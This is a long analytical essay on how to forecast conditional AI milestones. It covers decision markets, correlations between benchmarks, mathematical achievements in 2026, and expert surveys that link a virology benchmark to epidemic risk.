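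Such a trial requires a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of many people's time. Even 150 people is a small sample when so few of them complete the tasks. If the true completion rates were 5 and 15 percent, a trial with 75 people in each group would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

### Randomising some decisions

If funders run only the promising trials, the chance of success given that a trial takes place will also overstate the chance for proposals in general. Dynomight suggests collecting a hundred expensive but valuable proposals, letting people bet on all of them, and running five chosen by lottery. The funder refunds the bets on the other 95 and can use the forecasts from those bets to choose further trials.

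A question might read: "A foundation has a hundred proposals for trials of AI uplift and will run five, chosen at random. If this one is chosen, will the group with AI complete more tasks than the group without it?" *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the same scheme for choosing which scientific studies to replicate. If every study has the same 5 percent chance of selection, the market multiplies payoffs by twenty for the studies that are selected. Forecasters then have as much reason to be careful about one study as about any other.

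Chen and colleagues proved that an organisation can give traders a strict incentive for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that traders needn't know the exact rule for choosing, as long as they trust that it gives every option a chance. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the organisation must therefore sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rate as worse. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that an organisation that asks for advice and never chooses at random can get an honest estimate only of how good the recommended option is, not of how the others compare.

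An organisation can limit the losses from making decisions at random. Dynomight describes a rule under which it always carries out proposals priced above a threshold and carries out one in ten of the others, with bets ten times as large. Hanson notes that cancelling a change at random usually costs less than making one, and suggests that an organisation reject about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise accept. An AI company could delay one in twenty approved releases by lottery and ask forecasters how many security incidents its customers would report in the meantime. This gives good estimates of what happens without a release, but the estimates of what happens with one could still be biased, because the company chose which models to approve.

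*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes much less randomness. The organisation would cancel the market 99.9 percent of the time and decide as it likes, using the prices if it wishes. In the remaining 0.1 percent, it would choose at random and settle the bets. Bets pay out only when the choice is random, so traders have no reason to consider what a deliberate choice would reveal. Because traders would almost never be paid, an organisation that would normally spend $10,000 on subsidies would have to offer $10 million to attract them, but insurance against having to pay that sum could cost little more than $10,000. Readers objected that traders would have to tie up large sums in bets that are almost always cancelled, and that the method works only for decision makers who agree to it. It could not be used for a rival company's decision whether to release a model, for example, unless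 that company agreed to choose at random.

*Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* raises the further problem of manipulation. Suppose a contractor wants to win a government contract, the market settles 1 percent of the time, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80 percent of the time. The contractor could risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract on false bids and still expect to profit. This assumes that honest traders stay away. Subsidies that grow as settlement becomes rarer would give them a reason to bet against the contractor, though their earnings would vary enormously.

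The same critique shows why randomising a few decisions has almost no effect unless only the bets on those decisions settle. If bets on deliberate decisions settle too, randomising 5 percent of decisions leaves 95 percent of the connection between approval and hidden conditions in place.

Some events are close to random even though no one randomized them. Hanson has suggested markets on election results that count only if the vote is nearly tied. A similar question for AI would compare models that score just above and just below the threshold at which a company adds safeguards: "Among models within one point of the threshold, how many more users will obtain dangerous instructions from those below it than from those above it?" Few models will score that close to any threshold, and the answer would measure the effect of the safeguards rather than of the skill.

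### Holding general capability fixed

When nobody can run a randomised experiment, a forecasting question can hold the common cause fixed: "Suppose that at the end of 2027 the best public model scores between 70 and 75 on a broad index of AI capability that leaves out biology. How probable is a successful laboratory trial by the end of 2028 if that model has passed the virology test, and how probable is it if the model has failed?"

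In the example with a hundred futures, a forecaster would answer 0.6 to both parts if the index showed high capability and 0.1 to both if it showed low capability. The equal answers correctly show that passing has no effect. Now suppose that passing does help, and that a failure lowers the chances to 0.5 at high capability and 0 at low capability, an effect of ten percentage points at either level. The ordinary conditional question would give 0.51 after a pass and 0.06 after a failure, a gap of 45 points that is mostly due to the common cause.

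Anders_H considers this approach impractical for markets, because the number of questions doubles with every yes-or-no factor. Ten factors make 1,024 combinations, each with one question for a pass and another for a failure. People may also disagree about which factors matter, or change their minds before the question closes. A survey with one factor avoids most of these problems, but forecasters will rarely be scored on the interesting combinations. For example, only 5 of the hundred futures have both high capability and a failed test.

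Dynomight warns that one must control for everything that influences both events and nothing that results from the first. Controlling for general capability is sensible, but controlling for "how good AI is at giving laboratory advice" would remove the route by which virology skill might help a novice. A broad index measures capability only roughly, so controlling for it will still leave some of the common cause.

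### Asking about the steps

Another approach is to ask how A would lead to B. Parry and colleagues' survey covers some of the steps. Most forecasters thought that success at the trial's core tasks was strongly related to the ability to construct an influenza virus, but that the trial's results were less strongly related to the risk of an outbreak. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 1.3 percent if half of novices with AI succeeded at the core tasks, and 0.3 percent if only 5 percent did. Someone who can make a virus may not want to release it, and the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents.

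A chain of questions for the virology test could begin with how often the model will identify the cause when a novice describes a failed cell culture to it. The later questions would be how often the novice then carries out the remedy correctly, and how often that rescues the experiment. If the answers are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the model's advice rescues 28 percent of failed cultures. A model that scores higher on the test can improve only the first number, so even perfect diagnosis would raise the total only to 35 percent.

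Researchers can check each step in a small experiment, which is much easier than waiting for an outbreak or running a full trial. But forecasters have to answer more questions, which takes longer, and errors multiply along the chain. The chain also leaves out any route its author didn't think of, such as a model helping by persuading discouraged novices to try again. And two steps can appear connected because they share a common cause. For example, novices who describe their problem well may get better diagnoses and also be better at carrying out the remedy.

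### Asking about an intervention

Forecasters can also estimate P(B | do(A)) directly, if the question says who changes what. For example, a question could read, "Suppose a company takes its current model, trains it further on records of failed virology experiments, and changes nothing else. Its score rises from 40 to 60 percent. How likely is it that novices using the new version outperform novices using the old one?" It is useful to also ask this about a model trained on the test's own answers, because anyone who gives the same forecast for both is treating the score as if it were the skill.

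*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also asked experts to estimate epidemic risk under certain policies. Assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if the models were also protected against misuse and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. But governments might pass such a law because of a frightening incident, or because they are unusually competent in other ways, and respondents might factor either into their estimates. Adding that the law takes effect "for reasons unrelated to any incident or to recent progress in AI" would rule out the first explanation.

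The added words make the question harder to score. A company can train a model on failed experiments and observe the result, but no government will pass a law at random. Forecasters also have to imagine how strictly the law would be enforced, and two people who both answer 0.4 percent may be imagining quite different laws.

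## How closely do AI capabilities rise together?

The conditional probabilities so far have come from people's judgement. When both milestones are benchmark scores, researchers can instead estimate P(B|A) from recorded scores. Among models tested on both benchmarks, they find those that reached the mark on test A and calculate what share also reached the mark on test B.

The table shows ten invented models from three companies, P, Q and R. The pass mark is 60 percent on test A and 50 percent on test B.

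| Model | Released | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | January 2025 | 41 | 18 |
| Q1 | March 2025 | 48 | 22 |
| P2 | June 2025 | 57 | 35 |
| R1 | August 2025 | 62 | 31 |
| Q2 | October 2025 | 66 | 44 |
| P3 | December 2025 | 71 | 52 |
| R2 | February 2026 | 69 | 47 |
| Q3 | April 2026 | 78 | 61 |
| P4 | June 2026 | 83 | 66 |
| P4 mini | June 2026 | 72 | 53 |

Seven models pass test A, and four of those pass test B, so the estimate of P(B|A) is 4/7, or 57 percent. None of the three models that fail A passes B.

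The records also show a four-month lag between the first pass on A, by company R in August 2025, and the first pass on B, by company P in December 2025. Within individual companies, the lag varied. P passed both tests with the same model, Q took six months between them, and R had still not passed B ten months after passing A. Leaving R out because its lag isn't over yet would make the typical lag look too short.

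Four out of seven is weak evidence. Even if the models were independent, which they aren't, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 90 percent. P probably built P4 with much the same data and methods as P3, and may have trained P4 mini on P4's answers, so these three successes count for little more than one. Counting companies instead of models gives two out of three, which is consistent with almost any underlying rate.

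The release dates cause a further problem, because every model from August 2025 onwards passes test A and every earlier one fails it. To learn whether passing A matters apart from a model being newer, a researcher would need models released in the same months, some that pass A and some that fail it.

### Which scores get published

Published scores are a selected sample. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full table. Some scores are missing because the test is newer than the model, and others because companies choose which results to announce. If Q and R had published test B scores only for models that passed it, P(B|A) in the table above would be 100 percent.

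Companies also choose the test setup. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7 percent with its standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent only with a different setup. If the pass mark were 80 percent, the model would pass or fail depending on which score the researcher used. OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work.

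### One factor behind many scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models' ranking on a mathematics test therefore predicts their ranking on a coding test nearly as well as their ranking on another coding test does.

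Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. In the same way, reading ability is correlated with shoe size among all schoolchildren, but hardly at all among eight-year-olds. The correlation among this year's leading models is therefore probably weaker than 0.73.

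The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces all this to one number for each model. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using the method that Ho and colleagues published. The method assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. These values give an expected score for a model on a benchmark it has never taken, as long as it has taken enough others.

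In the published results, for example, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 2, GPT-4.5 should score 50 percent and GPT-5 about 75 percent. (Epoch AI rescales the numbers for the public index, where recent leaders are above 160.)

The single number fits the scores well, accounting on average for 71 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures slightly overstate the fit, because Ho and colleagues used the same scores to set the numbers. In a harder test, they used about 60 percent of the models that METR had tested to work out how capability relates to time horizon, then checked the result on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for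 single benchmarks.

A different method, principal component analysis, gives a lower figure. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The analysis used only benchmarks made since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. This narrower range of models makes a common factor look smaller. But the analysis also filled gaps in the table with the scores of similar models, which probably makes the factor look larger.

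Only one other component stood out from noise, and only barely. Models that ranked high on it tended to do well on tasks that involve operating a computer but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five highest-ranking models were all versions of Claude.

Nobody knows why one factor explains so much, but Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, but developers do all of it at once because customers want every skill. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become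 exceptional at mathematics.

In a deep world, a high score on test A is good evidence about any other mental task, while in a contingent world it is good evidence only about tasks that developers are also working on. A forecaster in a contingent world who has concluded from benchmark scores that all capabilities rise together could be badly wrong about a task that no company has had a reason to train for, such as advising a beginner at a laboratory bench.

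*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also disputes what the index measures. It argues that the index captures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which isn't the same as capability, and that people design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. Rankings are also noisy. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found substantial measurement noise in the aggregate scores.

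### Where models are uneven

A model's overall index score can hide differences between fields as large as the differences between competing models. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 overall but 167 in software. Someone who used the overall score to judge which of the two is better at software would therefore choose the wrong model.

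Using different tests can also reverse the general ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on Epoch AI's index but is five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Forecasting errors also show some unevenness across capabilities. In early 2025, an AI Digest survey asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year, and Epoch AI later helped analyse the 421 responses. If general capability alone had set the scores, and had risen faster than people expected, every score should have beaten its forecast. Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, reached 82 percent, well above the median forecast of 62. But SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, reached only 81 percent against a forecast of 88. Most of the benchmark forecasts were much closer than the same people's forecast for the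 combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, which was $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

The largest differences appear when a test requires reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and compared how often each model solved a family at least once in several attempts with how often it succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

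On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, and with four attempts they could solve every family of questions. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across all 18 models, the gap between the four-attempt score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with those than with text questions.

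These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the exam collects known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd. But even small error rates add up over a series of questions. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right 89 percent of the time and twenty in a row 54 percent of the time.

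A conditional forecast has to specify whether the target requires a single success or reliable success. Most jobs require reliable success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### Mathematics in 2026

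In mathematics, progress on the FrontierMath benchmark and real achievements came close together in time. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI divides it into Tiers 1 to 3, with 290 problems, and Tier 4, with the 48 hardest.

In 2025, 23 percent of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, meaning roughly that it could solve problems that take a doctoral student several days. Only 6 percent of the public agreed. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

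At first, scores rose about as fast as the better-informed forecasters expected. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Tier 4 was still far from solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of it, and that all models combined had solved only 19 percent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had scored 98 percent on a second version of Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by 12 September the model had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

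GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath Tier 4 show no sign of memorised answers, which are a concern because OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. The model solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones OpenAI couldn't see, although the difference may be due to chance.

The achievements came at almost the same time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems by the time the company announced the score. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, concerns how the prime numbers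 are distributed.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. So AI saturated the benchmark more than four years before the panel's date, and reached the prize milestone more than thirteen years before its date.

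### What the forecast should have been

Let A be the event that FrontierMath is saturated by the end of 2030, and B the event that AI helps with a prize problem by 2040. Suppose P(B) is 0.6 and, for illustration only, P(A) is 0.23. Given only these two probabilities, P(B|A) could be anything from 0 to 1.

A forecaster in 2025 still had good reasons to put P(B|A) well above 0.6. Saturation by 2030 would have shown that AI was progressing quickly, the skills are related, and at least nine years would have remained. An answer of 0.9 would have been sensible. It implies that P(B|not A) is (0.6 − 0.23 × 0.9)/0.77, or 0.51. That is also believable, since there would still be plenty of time before 2040 even after a slow start.

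That forecast would have been right about the outcome but probably wrong about the timing. Only 69 days passed between 12 September and 20 November. If the 90 percent chance of a proof by 2040 had reflected a constant yearly rate, the chance of a proof within 69 days would have been about 3 percent. The events of autumn 2026 are therefore surprising mostly because of the short lag, which the question did not cover.

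One case is very little evidence of whether 0.9 was the right number. If a colleague had answered 0.6, the proof would have been 1.5 times as likely on the higher forecast as on the lower one, so somebody who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust the one who said 0.9 slightly more, by 60 to 40. The 377 results of October don't count as 377 more cases, because they came from the same company's models in the same month. The forecast that assumed FrontierMath would stay unsaturated will never be scored.

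A general rise in mathematical ability across companies, the kind of common cause discussed earlier, explains the benchmark score and the proof better than the idea that the score led to the proof. OpenAI's model saturated FrontierMath, while Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude. Torres' digest also describes months of repeated, expert-guided work, so Alpöge and Claude may well have started before September.

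Mathematics also stands out because the link held there. A fair count would include pairs of milestones where it didn't, such as a record on the capabilities index, which was set, and Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which was not met. Still, two advantages that laboratory and office work lack give reason to expect a closer link in mathematics. First, a computer can check a proof, which helps in training and lets a mathematician discard thousands of failed attempts with little effort. Second, one success is enough, so the unreliability that Kelly and colleagues measured does little harm.

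Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove them in Lean within a fixed budget. A high score would itself be a mathematical achievement. Forecasting "AI solves an open Erdős problem" conditional on a good score would therefore be pointless, because getting a good score already requires solving open Erdős problems.

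### How far a new score should move a forecast

The correlations that Epoch AI reports suggest that, once general capability is known, a result on one benchmark typically doesn't help predict the result on another. The median benchmark has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the capabilities index. If two such benchmarks were related only through general capability, their correlation with each other would be about 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The actual median for pairs is lower, at 0.73, and even within a category it is only 0.79. The comparison is rough because each benchmark is part of the index, which inflates the 0.90. Particular pairs can still be linked by more than general capability, as the tests on which Claude does unusually well show.

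A forecaster who already knows a model's index value should therefore first work out what score to expect on the new test. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. If the new score is close to the curve, it adds almost no information, even if it sounds impressive, and the forecast for a second task should barely change.

If the score is a surprise, the forecaster has to divide the surprise between general capability and whatever is special to that test. Say that results on single benchmarks typically differ by 4 index points from what a model's true capability predicts, and that a new score is 8 points higher than expected. The share of the surprise to put down to general capability depends on how well the forecaster knew it beforehand:

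| | Many earlier scores | Hardly any earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about general capability (standard deviation) | 2 points | 8 points |
| Share of the surprise due to general capability | 2²/(2² + 4²) = 0.2 | 8²/(8² + 4²) = 0.8 |
| Rise in estimated capability | 1.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Expected score on a second test, previously 50 percent | 54 percent | 65 percent |

The last row uses an assumed slope of 0.1 per index point for the second test. The same score moves the forecast by 15 percentage points for an unfamiliar model and by 4 points for a model that testers have already examined thoroughly.

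The remaining 6.4 points of surprise for the well-known model are specific to the test. They may come from luck, a favourable setup, training aimed at the test, or real skill in its field. They should move the forecast further only for a target that uses the same skill. An unexpectedly high software score is a reason to expect better results on other programming tasks, but hardly any reason to expect them in mathematics. If a model that should get 60 percent on the virology test scores 62, that is almost no new evidence about a laboratory trial. A score of 80 percent would be evidence of unusual skill at troubleshooting experiments. How much that should raise the forecast for the trial depends on whether novices in it fail for lack of good advice.

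## What did experts think a virology benchmark implied about epidemic risk?

The virology test in the examples so far has a real counterpart, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025 to learn what a high AI score on the VCT, among other things, would imply about the risk of an epidemic. The results came out in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. By then an AI model had reached that score, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030.

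### Who took part and what they assumed

Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. They did this without any assumptions and under each of thirteen conditions about what language models could do in the first quarter of 2026. The capability would therefore exist for nearly two years before 2028 began.

The institute's two summaries describe that date slightly differently. A memo refers to evaluation results "achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, while the online announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, uses "performed". Readers may take "achieved" to mean that AI first reached the mark in early 2026, but "performed" would also include a model that had reached it a year earlier.

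The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had doctorates. The generalists were superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments.

The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that the institute invited about 1,500 experts to take the survey and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The 46 who finished are about 3 percent of those invited. The post's author thinks the recruitment was much less biased than in an earlier survey of people concerned about existential risk, but still gives the results little weight. People who will spend a day or two on AI and epidemics probably find the danger more credible than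 their colleagues do. One reader replied that virologists may not be good at judging what AI adds to the risk, and suggested asking them about particular steps, such as whether beginners can carry out key laboratory techniques.

### What the test measures

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the VCT as 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Many include images, and many come from problems the virologists had met in their own work. The designers tried to make the answers hard to find online and left out explicitly hazardous material. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, quote an average score of 22.1 percent for expert virologists, who had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities.

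The condition in the survey was harder than beating that average. AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists, and nobody yet knew what such a team would score. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, compared AI with teams only after seeing the forecasts. Participants therefore had to guess how good the virologists were as well as how good AI would become. Someone who overestimated the virologists would forecast the milestone too late even if they predicted AI's progress perfectly.

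Scores also depend on the version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full benchmark, not 322. Beam's developers left out the 172 that require images and warned against treating the result on the remaining 107 as a score on the whole test.

Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring and a high one ambiguous. A model that can't explain why an experiment failed will probably be little help to an attacker, but one that can may not be much help either, because the attacker also needs manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously helpful, and that 95 percent of dangerously helpful models would pass the test, along with half of the others. Failing would lower the 10 percent chance to about 1 percent, but passing would raise it only to 17 percent. Ho and Berg still give the VCT more weight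 than other biology benchmarks, because its questions are difficult and draw on practical knowledge that rarely appears in print.

### The forecasts

| What the forecaster assumes | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of gene orders | 0.4% |

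Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people from 0.3 to 1.5 percent adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the risk stayed at 1.5 percent for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 14 percent, compared with 3 percent at the lower rate.

Some of the other conditions raised the median by a similar amount. These increases can't be multiplied together, because a model that meets one condition will probably meet several, and much of each increase may reflect the same general progress in AI.

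The safeguards in the last row combine the gene-synthesis screening law described earlier with measures by AI companies. The companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would protect them against prompts designed to get around their refusals ("jailbreaks"). Together these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza condition had added. When AI had helped only 10 percent of non-experts, they also brought the estimate close to the baseline. But screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so part of the reduction may be unrelated to AI.

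The superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right, because both groups also expected some of the capabilities to arrive much later than they did.

The institute's chart shows a 95 percent confidence interval around each median. This interval indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, and can be narrow even when individual experts disagree widely. A later survey by Parry and colleagues, with different respondents and a slightly broader target, gives an idea of how much experts can disagree. Its median was also 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

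With answers so spread out, the median can be far below the average. For example, five forecasts of 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 percent have a median of 0.3 percent and an average of about 1.3 percent. The survey's 0.3 percent figure is the median, although TIME attributes it to the "average survey respondent".

### How probable can the condition have been?

Let A be a pass, meaning that AI matches the best team, and B the epidemic. Since P(A) × P(B|A) can't exceed P(B), the baseline and the conditional forecast together limit the probability of the condition:

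P(A) × 1.5% ≤ 0.3%, and therefore P(A) ≤ 0.3/1.5 = 20%

At exactly 20 percent, all the risk would be in futures with a pass, and an epidemic would be impossible without one. Anyone who sees some danger either way has to give a pass a lower probability:

| Epidemic risk without a pass | Implied probability of a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 4% |

This limit applies only if the 0.3 percent is an average over futures with and without a pass. One of the memo's charts labels it "unconditionally", which supports that interpretation. But TIME describes it as the risk in the world as participants saw it before they knew what current AI could do. Participants who understood "baseline" that way would have given something closer to P(B|not A). The limit would then not apply, because 0.3 percent without a pass and 1.5 percent with one are consistent with any value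 of P(A). For example, if the chance of a pass were 50 percent, the average over both futures would be 0.9 percent.

The forecasts of when AI would pass allow a rough check. If a forecaster at the start of 2025 gave even odds of a pass before 2031, and the same chance of a pass in each year that began without one, the chance of a pass by the end of March 2026 would be 13 percent, which is within the limit.

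But a pass later in 2026 or in 2027 would presumably raise the risk in 2028 too. The same forecaster should give a 29 percent chance of a pass before 2028. If every such pass implied a risk of 1.5 percent, futures with a pass would contribute 0.44 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the whole baseline. A forecaster who gives even odds of a pass before 2035 barely avoids this contradiction. That forecaster should give a 19 percent chance of a pass before 2028, so futures with a pass would contribute 0.28 points, leaving almost none of the baseline for futures without a pass.

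Either forecaster can avoid this problem by holding that a later pass is less dangerous, because attackers would have less time to use the model before the end of 2028 or because it would indicate slower progress. That view is sensible, but it means the 1.5 percent figure applies only to an early pass.

Medians don't have to obey the limit at all. In this invented group, each forecaster is coherent:

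| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Forecaster 2 | 30% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.52% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Median | 30% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

The medians for the epidemic match the institute's, but the median probability of a pass is 30 percent, above the supposed maximum of 20. Researchers would have to check each real participant's answers separately to find out whether those answers were coherent.

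The same table shows that the median can rise fivefold even when most forecasters raise their own estimates by less. The three forecasters raise theirs by factors of about 1.9, 2.9 and 7 if AI passes.

### Why did a test score count for more than direct help?

Experts' median estimate of epidemic risk was 1.5 percent if AI matched virologists on a written test, but 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. One would expect the second figure to be higher, since being able to make a virus brings someone much closer to causing an epidemic than being able to answer questions about failed experiments.

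The difference may mean very little. It is a quarter of a percentage point between two medians of a small group, and most of the experts may have ranked the two conditions the other way. For example, three experts might answer 0.5, 1.5 and 2 percent for the test and, respectively, 0.8, 1.25 and 3 percent for direct help. The medians would be 1.5 and 1.25 percent, although two of the three experts gave direct help the higher risk.

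A single expert could also give both figures without contradiction, because each condition is evidence about the rest of the world as well as a possible cause of an epidemic. For most participants, a pass in early 2026 meant that AI was years ahead of expectations, and such AI might help trained biologists or enable kinds of attack that the influenza question doesn't cover. Influenza synthesis is one ability in one group of people, and most people who acquire it will have no wish to hurt anyone. The 1.25 percent also isn't unusually low for a question of this kind. The simple risk model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 1.0 percent for lone attackers, although it assumes a smaller rise in the number of capable people.

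The two figures are harder to defend for an expert who is sure that any AI capable of giving so much help would also pass the test. For this expert, every future with widespread help is also a future with a pass. The 1.5 percent must then be an average of 1.25 percent, for passes with widespread help, and some higher figure for passes without it. If 30 percent of passes come with widespread help, the figure for the others is

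(1.5% − 0.3 × 1.25%) / 0.7 = 1.6%

So the expert would have to believe that an epidemic is more likely when fewer people can make influenza. This doesn't violate the rules of probability, but hardly anyone would accept it if an interviewer pointed it out. The dates may resolve this. If widespread help could arrive in 2027 without an early pass, then widespread help no longer implies the condition in the test question, and the expert can consistently regard the early pass as the worse sign.

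### The pass came early

Models were already improving on the VCT while the survey was open. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that a preview of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 beat the older GPT-4o by almost 10 percentage points. By April, o3 could match the top-performing team of virologists. That was about two months after the survey closed, almost a year before the date in the condition, and more than five years before most participants had expected it. The institute thought AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

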